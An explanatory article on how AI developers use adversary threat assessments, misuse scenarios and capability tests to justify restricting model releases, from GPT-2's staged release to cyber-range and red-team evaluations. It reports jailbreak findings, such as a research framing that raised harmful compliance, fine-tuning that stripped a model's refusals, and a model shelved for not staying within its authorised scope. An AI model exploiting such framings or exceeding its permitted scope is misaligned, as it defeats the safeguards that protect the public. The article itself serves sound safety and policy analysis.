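# Using adversary threat assessments to justify pre-deployment restrictions on AI systems

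## The argument from a hostile actor to a restricted release

AI developers sometimes restrict a model before its general release because they expect hostile people to misuse it. They may withhold the model, delay it, remove some of its abilities or admit only vetted users. The case for such a pre-deployment restriction depends on a threat assessment, which is a judgement of which adversaries exist, what they want, what they can do and what they are likely to attempt. An adversary is a person, group or state that would use an AI system to cause harm on purpose.

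### GPT-2, 2019

An early case that people still argue from is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced on 14 February 2019. It had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and OpenAI had trained it only to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. On familiar subjects such as Brexit, it produced a reasonable passage about half the time. This worried OpenAI, and *Better language models and their implications* (2019), which it published, lists four possible misuses: misleading news articles, impersonation of other people online, automated abusive or faked posts on social media, and automated spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money).

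So OpenAI published a much smaller version of the model with a technical paper, and kept back the full model's weights, the training code and the dataset. It called the decision an experiment, and admitted that it was unsure the decision was right and that some researchers could reproduce the work. It hoped that fewer organisations would do so at first, and that the field would have longer to discuss the consequences. A later Stanford survey, *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), describes the move as an attempt to buy time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt.

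In its 2019 report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, OpenAI sorted possible misusers into three tiers by skill and resources. The lowest tier consisted of people with little skill and little money, some ideologically motivated and some merely curious. The middle tier consisted of people who could program moderately well and might build a malicious product. The highest tier consisted of advanced persistent threats, which are skilled, well-funded groups, often state-backed, that pursue an aim over years.

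OpenAI released the model in stages. The February version had 124 million parameters, 8% of the full size by MIT Technology Review's count. A version with 355 million followed in May and one with 774 million in August, and Synced (2019) reported the release of the full model, with code and weights, on 5 November. Outside researchers at Cornell, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, the University of Oregon and the University of Texas at Austin got the larger versions early. They studied how readers respond to synthetic text, how extremists might use the model, what biases it had and how well software could detect its output. OpenAI said a bad finding from any of these groups could change the schedule.

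OpenAI found very little misuse in nine months of monitoring. In November it reported some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no accompanying code, documentation or incidents. It acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. Its monitoring was weakest for the most capable actors on its scale, such as states, because their planning isn't public the way an amateur's forum post is.

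Critics also complained that the model was easy to copy. In the spring of 2019 Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, trained a model of the same size. He wrote in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* that this took about 200 hours of his time, 600 to 800 euros in cloud fees and roughly a week on hardware that Google let him use. He planned to publish the result on 1 July unless somebody gave him a convincing reason not to. In August OpenAI wrote that nobody had yet publicly released a full-size model, though by then it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2.

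That changed the same month, when Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues published their own 1.5-billion-parameter version, including the weights, in *OpenGPT-2*. Two master's students at Brown University with no earlier experience in language modelling built it using about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. *OpenGPT-2* argued that OpenAI's strategy relied on the mistaken assumption that the model was hard to reproduce.

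The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defends the decision and rejects the comparison with older tools such as Photoshop, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to make and that people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth. The fast.ai post *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), published the day after the announcement, makes a case for release, though its author does not claim to know which side is right.

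Jack Clark, who handled policy at OpenAI at the time and later co-founded Anthropic, reviewed the episode five years on in *Import AI 375* (Clark, 2024). He wrote that every misuse on the list did happen, but mostly much later, with far better systems, and with less effect than he had expected. The most disruptive use was probably mass-producing low-quality text to make money, which OpenAI had not listed. He attributed part of the error to imagining an "evil OpenAI", a misuser as skilled and well funded as the laboratory itself. Few such groups exist, and misuse at scale came only after interfaces became simple enough for everyone else.

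### Capability and intent

The usual way of breaking a threat into parts comes from the study of international relations. In 1958 the political scientist J. David Singer wrote that

Threat-perception = estimated capability × estimated intent.

In *The origin of threat assessment*, Greenhough traced the equation to Singer's paper after finding it in common use among defence analysts, who still use it. Singer was writing about disarmament, and multiplying capability by intent mattered to his argument because the threat falls to zero if either does. He proposed reducing capability by moving weapons into the custody of the United Nations. As Greenhough observes, the Cold War threat ended instead because the intent disappeared when the Soviet Union fell.

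The equation calculates perceived threat from two estimates. An analyst who doubles the estimate of intent therefore doubles the perceived threat, even if nothing in the world has changed.

Capability is easier to observe than intent. Factories, missiles and trained staff take years to build up, and they leave traces. Intent can't be observed directly and can change in a day, and those who hold it have reasons to hide it or to bluff. Robert Jervis made the related point in *Deterrence and Perception* that it is easier to judge how much harm a state could inflict than to estimate whether it would carry out a threat to do so.

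The gap between evidence of capability and evidence of intent is wider for AI. A developer can measure what its model does by running it, but has to infer adversaries' intent from forum posts, suspicious accounts and the opinions of specialists. Developers may be tempted to assume that somebody wants to cause any harm the model could help with, which sets intent to one in Singer's equation and turns the threat assessment into a capability test. This is a fair shortcut for phishing, since phishers are plentiful. For rarer and worse harms, the assumption needs its own evidence because much of the argument depends on it.

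### Five premises

Three more terms make the argument precise. The *baseline* is what the adversary could already do without the system in question, using other tools, people and models. *Uplift* is the improvement over that baseline in the adversary's chance of success, speed or scale. *Marginal risk* is the extra expected harm from releasing this system, given everything already available:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it.

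An invented example shows why the subtraction matters. Suppose that 100 groups attempt a certain fraud each year and 10% succeed with existing tools. A new model raises the success rate to 12%. The release adds two successful frauds a year, though all twelve might be committed with the model's help. If a rival model already gives the same 12%, the release adds none. If instead the new model is so convenient that 50 more groups attempt the fraud, 18 succeed rather than 10. The release then adds eight successful frauds, four times as many as the change in success rate alone would add.

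The argument for a restriction then has five premises:

1. Some adversary wants the harm.
2. The system gives that adversary uplift.
3. No substitute gives the same uplift.
4. Safeguards on a general release would not hold well enough.
5. The restriction prevents or delays more harm than it costs.

A careful estimate of uplift already accounts for existing substitutes, because they are part of the baseline. The argument has a separate premise that nobody else will supply the same help soon, because the baseline changes over time. Safeguards are measures that keep users from obtaining harmful help, such as trained refusals, monitoring, account bans and classifiers (separate AI systems that screen requests and answers and block the dangerous ones).

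A developer does not need to be certain of every premise. If it gave each of the first four an 80% chance, and they were independent, the chance that all four hold would be about 41%. That could justify holding back a model that might help to kill thousands of people, but it would be weak support for holding back a spam tool. The severity of the harm matters when the developer weighs the harm prevented against the drawbacks of the restriction.

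### How the premises fared with GPT-2

OpenAI had decent evidence of hostile intent in general, since political actors were already using fake accounts and dedicated teams to harass people online. It is less clear whether any of them wanted this particular tool, because the monitoring found only discussion.

The evidence that GPT-2 would help an adversary was weaker than it looked. Researchers at Cornell found that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2 articles credible, against 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*. A person had first picked out the better samples, as a disinformation operation would. The Middlebury group showed that someone could adapt the model to produce propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. Both studies tested what the model could write, but neither measured how much time or money it would save an adversary compared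 with having a person write the same propaganda. Clark conceded in 2024 that OpenAI had not run enough experiments and had nothing to support the item about impersonation.

In the last stage of GPT-2's release, OpenAI reasoned about marginal risk, though not by that name. Readers had rated the credibility of the full model's output at 6.91 out of 10, and that of the 774-million-parameter version, which was already public, at 6.72. OpenAI cited this small difference as a reason to release the full model.

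The premise about substitutes stopped holding after about six months. Until August, the groups that could have published a full-size model had mostly held back, and some of them, including Hugging Face and the Allen Institute for AI with the University of Washington, had adopted staged release themselves. So OpenAI's restriction lasted partly because others chose to respect it. Then the Brown students published their model, and by November other developers had released models larger than GPT-2. OpenAI finished its schedule anyway, to give the field a complete test case. Copying the model kept getting cheaper. Clark put the cost of training GPT-2 at about $50,000 in 2019 and $250 in 2024. Andrej Karpathy, in a post that Willison (2026) quoted, put the original cost at $43,000 and said he had reached about $73, a 600-fold drop in seven years.

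Safeguards got little testing because the release under discussion was a download. Once people have a model's weights on their own machines, the developer can't monitor how they use the model or take it back. The only protection that could still work after a download was software to recognise GPT-2's output. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of that output, but OpenAI thought a working system would need to catch 99.9% or more. The premise therefore held for a downloadable model. But a developer can also keep the weights and let the public use the model on its own servers, behind filters. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* describes how the industry did this with GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and how "secure it, then release it" became the normal practice.

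Nobody has shown that the restriction did more good than harm. The lack of observed misuse could mean that the restriction worked or that there was little to prevent. The evidence somewhat favours the second explanation, because the 774-million-parameter model, which was nearly as convincing as the full one, was free to download from August, and OpenAI still saw no strong evidence of misuse by November. Gokaslan and colleagues argued that withholding large language models also hampered defenders, because the models were the best available means of spotting machine-written text. Clark, who helped to make the decision, suspects that the slow release provoked people into replicating the model to prove OpenAI wrong, and that a plain open release would have led to fewer copies. He acknowledges that this is a guess.

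Chip Huyen, then an engineer at Nvidia, told reporters in 2019 that a staged release did little good for work so easy to replicate, but that it might set a useful precedent.

### From blocked topics to no release

Developers have a range of restrictions to choose from. In rough order of severity:

1. *Blocked topics.* Anybody can use the model, and refusals or classifiers stop certain requests.
2. *Hosted access only.* Anybody can use the model on the developer's servers, where the developer can monitor use and ban accounts. Nobody gets the weights.
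3. *Trusted access.* The public gets a limited service, and users whose identity and purpose the developer has checked get the sensitive capability as well.
4. *A reduced model.* The developer removes an ability for everyone or publishes only a smaller version, as OpenAI did in February 2019.
5. *Delay.* The full model stays inside the company until a set date or until some condition holds.
6. *Partners only.* A few chosen organisations get the model, as with GPT-2's research partners and, in 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.
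7. *No release.* The model stays inside the company for good.

The order is only rough. A two-week delay burdens users less than a permanently reduced model, and restrictions can be combined, as in GPT-2's staged release, which used a reduced model, a delay and a partner programme. How severe a restriction has to be depends largely on how well safeguards work. If a classifier reliably stops the one dangerous kind of request, the case for denying everyone access is weak.

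In a partner programme, the developer picks who examines its model, so an auditor who publishes unflattering results may fear losing access to the next model. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* recommends that a neutral third party choose who gets early access.

Developers use the same restrictions to guard against a model acting outside its instructions when no hostile user is involved. They base that judgement on the model's behaviour in tests, not on an adversary's intent or baseline. For example, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because, according to Reuters (2026) in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

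## How a misuse scenario is built

A misuse scenario is a step-by-step account of how a given adversary would use an AI system to cause a given harm. Developers usually call writing one *threat modelling*, a term borrowed from cybersecurity and national security. The list of misuses OpenAI published with GPT-2 named four harms, but it didn't explain what a spammer or propagandist would have to do, or which part of the job the model would make easier. Later methods include those details.

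The analyst picks a harm and an adversary, breaks the attack into stages, finds the hardest stage, and asks whether the model would remove that obstacle. In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, surveyed how its members do this. Some analysts begin with a catastrophe and ask how AI could enable it, while others begin with what a model can do and ask how somebody might abuse it. The Forum thinks good threat modelling usually does both.

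### Choosing the harm

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, whose second version appeared in April 2026, starts with the catastrophic outcomes Meta wants to prevent. For each outcome, Meta writes one or more *threat scenarios* that could lead to it, then names the *enabling capabilities* a model would need to contribute. One outcome is the spread of known, medium-impact chemical or biological weapons to people of low or moderate skill. In one scenario for this outcome, a small cell of such people gains enough scientific ability to do complex laboratory work. The enabling capabilities include graduate-level knowledge of biology and chemistry, and the ability to explain technical material to a non-expert.

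An outcome has to pass four tests to get onto Meta's list:

- *Plausible.* Meta can trace a causal path to the outcome and simulate at least one scenario along it.
- *Catastrophic.* The harm would be large, devastating and possibly irreversible.
- *Net new.* Existing tools, without general-purpose AI, don't allow the same actor to do the same thing at the same scale and cost.
- *Instantaneous or irremediable.* The damage is immediate, or nobody could stop it once it had begun.

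The Frontier Model Forum lists nearly the same four features. The "net new" test compares harms with the baseline when they are being chosen, so analysts don't develop scenarios that need no AI. The simulation requirement is more problematic because it can exclude a harm, however likely, if nobody knows how to test for it.

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) take a more mechanical approach in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. They work at SaferAI, which studies AI risk, and have applied their method mainly to cyberattacks. They list the possible actors, targets and types of attack, which gives 560 combinations in their example. They then remove the implausible ones, such as hobbyists attacking well-guarded defence systems, and favour attacks that have been common in the past and that a language model would help with. They acknowledge that this favours familiar attacks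 over new kinds, but argue that they look only twelve months ahead and that new kinds probably make up a small part of the risk in that time.

### Choosing the adversary

The same attack can be out of reach for one adversary and routine for another, so a scenario has to specify who carries it out. A simple scale has four tiers:

| Tier | Main obstacles | What a model might add |
|---|---|---|
| Lone novice | Knowledge, practical skill, money | Explanations and help when something goes wrong |
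| Criminal group | Staff time, too few specialists | Cheaper and more frequent attacks |
| Well-funded organisation | Recruiting experts without attracting attention | Expert work with fewer experts |
| State | Time and the risk of retaliation | Speed |

Published scales of attacker capability differ in the details. Murray and colleagues use one from RAND, an American research organisation, that runs from OC1 (hobbyist hackers) to OC5 (top-priority operations by the most capable states). Meta distinguishes actors by skill and matches them to different harms. In its chemical and biological scenarios, people with modest skills obtain a known medium-impact weapon, while well-resourced experts produce a high-impact one or speed up the development of something new.

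There are many novices, and a model may teach them a lot, but they also tend to fail at stages where a model can't help. States can already hire experts, so they fail at few stages and may gain little from a model. The Frontier Model Forum reports that, for weapons of mass destruction, developers focus on scenarios in which AI gives people with few resources an ability that only a handful of well-resourced actors had before.

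Choosing the wrong tier is easy. According to Clark, OpenAI did so in 2019 when it imagined an "evil OpenAI" misusing GPT-2.

The U.S. AI Safety Institute, then part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), recommends in *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1, 2025) that developers write *threat profiles* before they train a model. A threat profile identifies the actor, the chain of tasks that leads to the harm, how the model's abilities affect each task, and the harm itself. A criminal organisation and a state might both want a model that finds software vulnerabilities, but they would use it differently, so each gets its own profile. The institute also advises developers to consider how many malicious actors exist and how willing and able they are to act.

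The guidance is voluntary, and the 2025 text is a second draft. Comments closed on 15 March 2025. Digital Policy Alert tracks the draft's progress on its page *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk*, which lists no later step.

### Stages and bottlenecks

Most serious attacks involve a series of tasks, and a model can help with only some of them. The U.S. AI Safety Institute points out that an adversary often also needs physical infrastructure, a means of distribution or the ability to carry out complicated physical work. Existing controls on dangerous materials may therefore affect the outcome far more than the model does.

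Meta applies this reasoning to nuclear weapons. It judges that the strong bottleneck is access to materials, not expert knowledge, and a model can supply only the knowledge. Meta has so far kept nuclear and radiological risk among the subjects it is studying.

For cyberattacks, there is some evidence about where the obstacles are. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) uses a scheme from the defence company Lockheed Martin to divide attacks into seven stages: reconnaissance, weaponisation (preparing the malicious software), delivery, exploitation, installation, command and control, and "actions on objectives" (the theft or damage itself). The team drew on more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks to choose seven typical kinds of attack, including phishing and malware.

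Rodriguez and colleagues selected thirteen damaging attacks from 2010 onwards, including Stuxnet, WannaCry and SolarWinds, to find out which stages cost attackers the most. They asked ten of Google's offensive security experts to estimate the days of labour and the direct spending needed to repeat each stage, assuming that a Google specialist of median skill did the work without AI. The researchers converted the days into money using a salary of $500,000, and called a stage a bottleneck if it took at least 10% of the attack's total resources.

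Weaponisation was a bottleneck in nine of the thirteen attacks and took about 36% of the resources on average. Reconnaissance was a bottleneck in seven and took 19%. Installation was a bottleneck in only two and took 3%. The SolarWinds attack alone raised the average cost of actions on objectives from $16,500 to $525,000.

These costs are for a Google specialist, so they don't apply directly to other tiers. A novice who can't write malicious software faces a barrier at weaponisation that a salary figure doesn't measure, while for a state the same work is an ordinary expense.

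Murray and colleagues estimate the probability of completing each stage instead of the cost of completing it. They think probability suits more kinds of harm, because a cost has to combine time, money and knowledge in one unit. They also discuss how finely to divide an attack. Small steps are easier to estimate and to match to a test of a model. But if the steps are too small, experts may picture different ways of completing each one, and the combined estimate may describe an attack that nobody would carry out.

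Once an analyst has found a bottleneck, the developer knows what to test. Meta's more demanding cyber tests include checking whether a model can automate any step that the company's threat modelling identified as a current bottleneck.

### A worked example

Suppose that 1,000 groups have a motive for a certain attack, and that 5% of them attempt it in a given year, once each. Every attempt has to get through planning, supplies, construction and delivery, which succeed with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.6. The expected number of successful attacks is

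1,000 × 0.05 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.6 = 1.35 a year.

Of the 50 attempts, 45 get through planning, 22.5 through supplies, 2.25 through construction and 1.35 through delivery. Construction is the bottleneck because 90% of the attempts that reach it fail there. Slightly more attempts fail at supplies (22.5 against 20.25), but only because more attempts reach that stage.

Now suppose that a new model raises the chance of success at construction from 0.1 to 0.3. The expected number of attacks triples to 4.05 a year. If the model instead made planning certain to succeed, raising it from 0.9 to 1.0, the number would rise only to 1.5. Perfect help at each stage in turn would have these effects:

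| Stage | Chance of success now | Attacks a year if success were certain |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 0.9 | 1.50 |
| Supplies | 0.5 | 2.70 |
| Construction | 0.1 | 13.50 |
| Delivery | 0.6 | 2.25 |

A model could therefore be excellent at planning attacks yet add very little risk. To save work, Murray and colleagues don't ask experts to estimate uplift for any step in their cyber models that already succeeds more than 85% of the time, since even perfect help there would raise total risk by less than a fifth.

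The analyst calculates expected harm by multiplying the expected number of attacks by the damage each one does. If an attack costs its victims $100 million, the model that helps with construction adds 2.7 attacks and $270 million of expected damage a year, which is its marginal risk if nothing else changes.

But other things probably would change. If construction became easier, more groups might try. If the share attempting the attack doubled to 10%, the expected number would be 8.1 instead of 4.05. Murray and colleagues estimate the number of actors separately from the number of attempts each one makes, because a model can both attract new attackers and let existing ones work faster. Their calculation doesn't link either number to the chance of success, though they acknowledge that better odds would probably attract more attempts. Adversaries may also change their plans in response to a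 restriction, which a static calculation like this one leaves out.

### How a wrong guess carries through

Because the calculation multiplies its inputs, an error in one of them produces the same proportional error in the answer. If only 1% of the groups attempt an attack instead of 5%, the expected number of attacks without the model falls from 1.35 to 0.27, and the number the model adds falls from 2.7 to 0.54. The share of groups that attempt an attack is often the least certain input because it depends on intent.

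The model triples the number of attacks, whatever the true share is. A scenario can be right about which ability matters and badly wrong about how many attacks to expect. This limits its use in a release decision, because the developer has to compare the harm prevented with the drawbacks of the restriction, and a ratio doesn't give the size of that harm.

Moderate errors in several inputs can compound into a large one. If an analyst overestimates all six numbers in the example by half, the answer is about eleven times too high, and the true figure is 0.12 attacks a year, or roughly one every eight years. If the six errors were independent, they would partly cancel, and the answer would typically be off by a factor of two or three. But an expert who is too pessimistic about one stage may well be too pessimistic about the rest.

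Murray and colleagues try to show this uncertainty in their results. They ask each expert for a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident they are that the true value lies in that range. They then run a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats the calculation many times with values drawn at random from those ranges. Each run uses only one expert's estimates, so that person's general optimism or pessimism isn't averaged away. Murray and colleagues warn that the method probably underestimates the total when a few extreme attacks cause most of the damage.

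### When the stages are not independent

Multiplying the stage probabilities gives the right answer if each one is the chance of passing that stage *given that the attempt has passed all the earlier ones*. Murray and colleagues ask for estimates in this form. An analyst who instead uses each stage's average success rate across all groups assumes that the stages are independent, which is often false because skilled groups tend to do better at every stage.

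Take the same 50 attempts, but let skilled groups make 10 of them and unskilled groups make 40:

| | Planning | Supplies | Construction | Delivery | Successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 skilled attempts | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 2.59 |
| 40 unskilled attempts | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.025 | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| All 50 attempts | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 2.79 |

The averages in the bottom row match those in the original example, but the expected number of successes is 2.79, about twice the earlier figure. Skilled groups account for 93% of those successes.

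Suppose the model again raises the average success rate at construction to 0.3, but only by helping unskilled groups, whose rate goes from 0.025 to 0.275. The total becomes 4.77 attacks a year, which is 1.98 more than without the model. This increase is smaller than the 2.7 in the simple calculation, mainly because unskilled groups fail more often at supplies, so fewer of their attempts reach construction, where the model could help. They also fail somewhat more often at delivery. The simple calculation ignored differences in skill, so it underestimated the number of attacks without the model and overestimated how many the model added.

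Analysts can also make the opposite error when a general-purpose model helps with several stages at once, because the gains multiply. In the original example, doubling the success rate at both supplies and construction would quadruple the number of attacks. An analyst who tested each stage separately and looked only at the largest improvement would predict only a doubling.

One remedy is to treat skill as a separate factor that affects several stages. Murray and colleagues use a Bayesian network, a type of model that allows this. It can also represent alternative routes, such as getting into a computer system by tricking an employee or by exploiting a software flaw. An adversary who can try both routes fails only if neither works.

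### Who supplies the numbers

Engineers who assess nuclear plants can often estimate the chance of a failure from records of past component failures. AI developers have few comparable records. The Frontier Model Forum says that most of the developers' risk estimates are qualitative, and that the numerical ones often come from asking experts.

Meta relies on its own staff and, where it considers this appropriate, outside specialists. For some catastrophic risks, it says it must work with government officials, who have knowledge that others lack. Rodriguez and colleagues used only experts from Google. Murray and colleagues look for people who know both AI and the field in question, and bring in experienced forecasters to question their reasoning.

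These experts often disagree, and the methods for handling this vary. In the Google DeepMind study, two experts estimated the costs of seven of the thirteen attacks, read each other's reasoning and could then revise their figures. For each of the other six, one expert made the initial estimate and a second commented anonymously.

Murray and colleagues use the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate). Each expert first makes a private estimate, so that nobody follows the most confident person in the group. The experts then discuss their answers and make a second estimate, and the researchers combine the second estimates.

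Combining the experts' answers can hide an important disagreement. Suppose one expert puts the chance of success at construction at 0.02 and another puts it at 0.3. Their average of 0.16 gives 2.16 attacks a year in the original example, while their separate estimates give 0.27 and 4.05. A developer that sees only the average won't know that one of its experts expects fifteen times as many attacks as the other. Murray and colleagues recommend looking for the disagreements that affect the result most, because more research is most useful there.

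Meta acknowledges that experts disagree considerably about how AI will develop and how quickly. Its framework doesn't describe a formal way of combining their views and leaves the final risk rating to two executives.

Murray and colleagues also tested whether an expert would notice bad numbers. They gave a cybersecurity reviewer twelve probabilities to assess, with reasons for each. They had falsified three of the probabilities and the reasons for them, and he objected to all three. This is mildly reassuring, but they tested only one reviewer, and noticing planted errors is easier than knowing the correct values.

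Expert time is also scarce, as a single risk model can take each expert up to a month of part-time work. Murray and colleagues therefore had a language model make estimates too, playing five invented security specialists. Its estimates closely matched those of only one of the two groups of human experts. This is weak support for using the language model, and it suggests that the estimates also depend on which human experts are chosen.

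The Center for Democracy & Technology and Data & Society, two American non-profits, raised a broader objection in their 2024 comments on NIST's first draft, arguing that technical experts should not assess misuse on their own and that developers should also consult social scientists, public health experts, advocacy groups and the people misuse would likely target. Their argument is strongest for the inputs that have little to do with AI. Someone who can judge whether a model solves a chemistry problem has no special knowledge of how many people want to commit a poisoning, or how quickly a hospital would recognise one.

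### Vivid scenarios and likely ones

A detailed scenario can feel more likely than it is. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the *conjunction fallacy*, the mistake of judging two events together to be more probable than one of them alone. The pair can't be more probable, because whenever both events happen, each one happens.

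Tversky and Kahneman showed that professionals make the mistake too. In 1982 they asked one group of forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* that the two powers would break off relations. The second group's estimates were about three times as high. The invasion made the break easier to imagine by supplying a reason for it.

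A misuse scenario describes a group with a grievance that makes a plan, finds supplies, gets help from a model and carries out an attack. It includes a reason for each stage, and each detail makes the next one more believable. Yet in the worked example, an attempt has only a 2.7% chance of success without the model and an 8.1% chance with it. Writing down a probability for each stage and multiplying them helps to correct the impression that an attack is likely to succeed, though a vivid story may also have influenced the individual estimates.

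A defender of scenarios can reply that they are meant to locate obstacles, not to predict attacks. Murray and colleagues argue that building a scenario is useful even before anyone adds numbers, because it shows where the bottlenecks are and which tests would reduce uncertainty most. The conjunction fallacy matters little for this use. If most attempts fail at construction, a developer should test whether its model helps with that step, even if the whole attack is improbable.

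The reply is weaker when a developer uses the scenario to justify a restriction, because the developer then needs some idea of how likely the harm is. Meta's plausibility test requires a causal path but no minimum probability, and the Frontier Model Forum says a risk can be credible even if it is unlikely. This approach is sensible for deciding what to investigate when the harm could be catastrophic, but it is a mistake to later treat a scenario as likely because it was on the list of scenarios to investigate.

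A low probability for one scenario doesn't show that the harm is unlikely, because an adversary might reach the same result by a route that nobody wrote down. Meta says it can't claim to have anticipated every threat scenario. Murray and colleagues leave unknown routes out of their calculation for simplicity, and acknowledge that they haven't included every path to success.

Numbers at least make a scenario easier to prove wrong. Murray and colleagues describe a risk model that predicts a tenfold rise in damage. If the yearly figures then show no effect, the analysts have good reason to review their estimates. A prediction that damage will rise "significantly" is much harder to check.

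## Testing whether a model would help an adversary

Once a misuse scenario shows which stage of an attack is hardest, the developer has to find out whether its model makes that stage easier. The four main kinds of test developers use, from least to most realistic, are sets of exam questions, simulated tasks, red-teaming (in which experts play the adversary), and controlled trials (in which some people work with the model and others without it).

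Only a controlled trial measures uplift directly. The other tests measure proxies that should correlate with uplift, such as knowledge of virology. People who accept the same test scores can still disagree about the danger because they disagree about how well the proxies predict uplift.

### Question sets

A benchmark is a set of written questions used to test models. The Virology Capabilities Test, for example, contains questions about how to fix laboratory experiments that have gone wrong. METR (2026), a research non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, reports that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on such questions in their own specialities.

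Developers can run an exam on every new model within days. The main technical worry is that a model may find the answers online. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tried to prevent this. Biologists with doctorates wrote out unpublished procedures that they had used in the laboratory. They then described the result of getting a step wrong, and the model had to find the mistake.

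Nobody carries out an experiment when a model answers test questions. A high score doesn't show that a novice would know what to ask, notice a wrong answer, or have the manual skill to follow a right one. Most of OpenAI's biology questions are also harmless proxies for the dangerous work described in a threat scenario.

Some tests measure whether a model refuses requests rather than what it knows. For *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (2026), Tech Against Terrorism, a non-profit that works against terrorist use of the internet, put almost 2,500 prompts drawn from terrorist use cases to 27 models. The models refused outright in 57% of cases. In another 15%, they opened with a refusal but then supplied the content. Giving research as the purpose of a request, with nothing else changed, raised compliance from 17% to 42%. Two open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) complied with 89%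 and 100% of requests after deliberate tampering had removed their safety training.

Tech Against Terrorism says that about a third of the replies gave "usable uplift", meaning help beyond what a web search easily finds. However, the graders only compared texts, and no one tried to use them. A reply can be better than a web search and still not get an attacker past the stage where most attempts fail.

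Tech Against Terrorism regards its results as a minimum because it asked single questions in English with no follow-up and covered only 26 of 151 use cases. That is a reasonable claim about how much the models would disclose to a persistent user. But for a release decision, the differences between the 27 models matter more than their average. An adversary can choose the most compliant model, so a developer that tightens its own refusals may only send that adversary to another model.

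### Simulated tasks

In a simulated task, the model has to do the work itself. Such tasks suit cybersecurity because engineers can build a realistic computer network for a model to attack without hurting anyone. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, calls such a network a cyber range. Its range "The Last Ones" imitates a company's network, and a complete attack on it takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete them.

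AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range. It finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later checkpoint (saved version) of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10.

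With only ten attempts, a gap of three or more successes would appear by chance about one time in four even if the two checkpoints were equally good. The improvement is probably real, however, because the later checkpoint also finished AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. A developer that tests an early checkpoint may therefore release a more capable model than the one it tested.

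The ranges leave out much of what makes a real attack hard. AISI gives the model network access at the start, so it doesn't have to break in. The ranges have no defenders watching, no defensive software, and no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm. A model could finish "The Last Ones" by a route that would get a real intruder noticed within minutes. AISI concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable networks once it has access to them, and can't say whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

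Other features of the test make the models look weaker than they are. AISI limited each attempt to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), and Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached that limit. A rich attacker could use more. "Cooling Tower" imitates industrial equipment, but when Mythos Preview failed it in April, the model had got stuck in the ordinary office-computer sections, so the failure is little evidence of how well it can attack industrial equipment.

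### Red-teaming and the worst case

In red-teaming, specialists try to get past a model's safeguards, obtain the most harmful help they can, and judge whether that help would be useful. This shows what a skilled and persistent person can get from the model, but not whether a less skilled adversary could get the same help or whether anyone could turn it into a working attack.

A developer can test how much its model would help an adversary by retraining the model to be dangerous. OpenAI did so before it released gpt-oss, an open-weight model, in August 2025. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train out its refusals, so testing how often the published version refuses would miss the main risk. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI imagined an adversary with technical expertise and millions of dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They trained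 gpt-oss until it refused almost nothing, then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

They compared the retrained gpt-oss with OpenAI's "High" threshold, which in biology means that a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High, and the retrained gpt-oss did worse than o3 on all but one of OpenAI's own biology tests, where it was one point better. On tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it did about as well as o3. It also scored below o3 in hacking, and none of the models got through OpenAI's simulated networks without hints.

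Wallace and colleagues also compared the retrained gpt-oss with open-weight models from DeepSeek and other developers that adversaries could already download. The retrained gpt-oss was usually the most capable in biology, but not by much. In SecureBio's tests, it beat DeepSeek's model by about 3 to 5 points. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add only a small risk.

These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and agreed that the model did not reach High even after retraining. METR (2025) reviewed the method externally but did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights.

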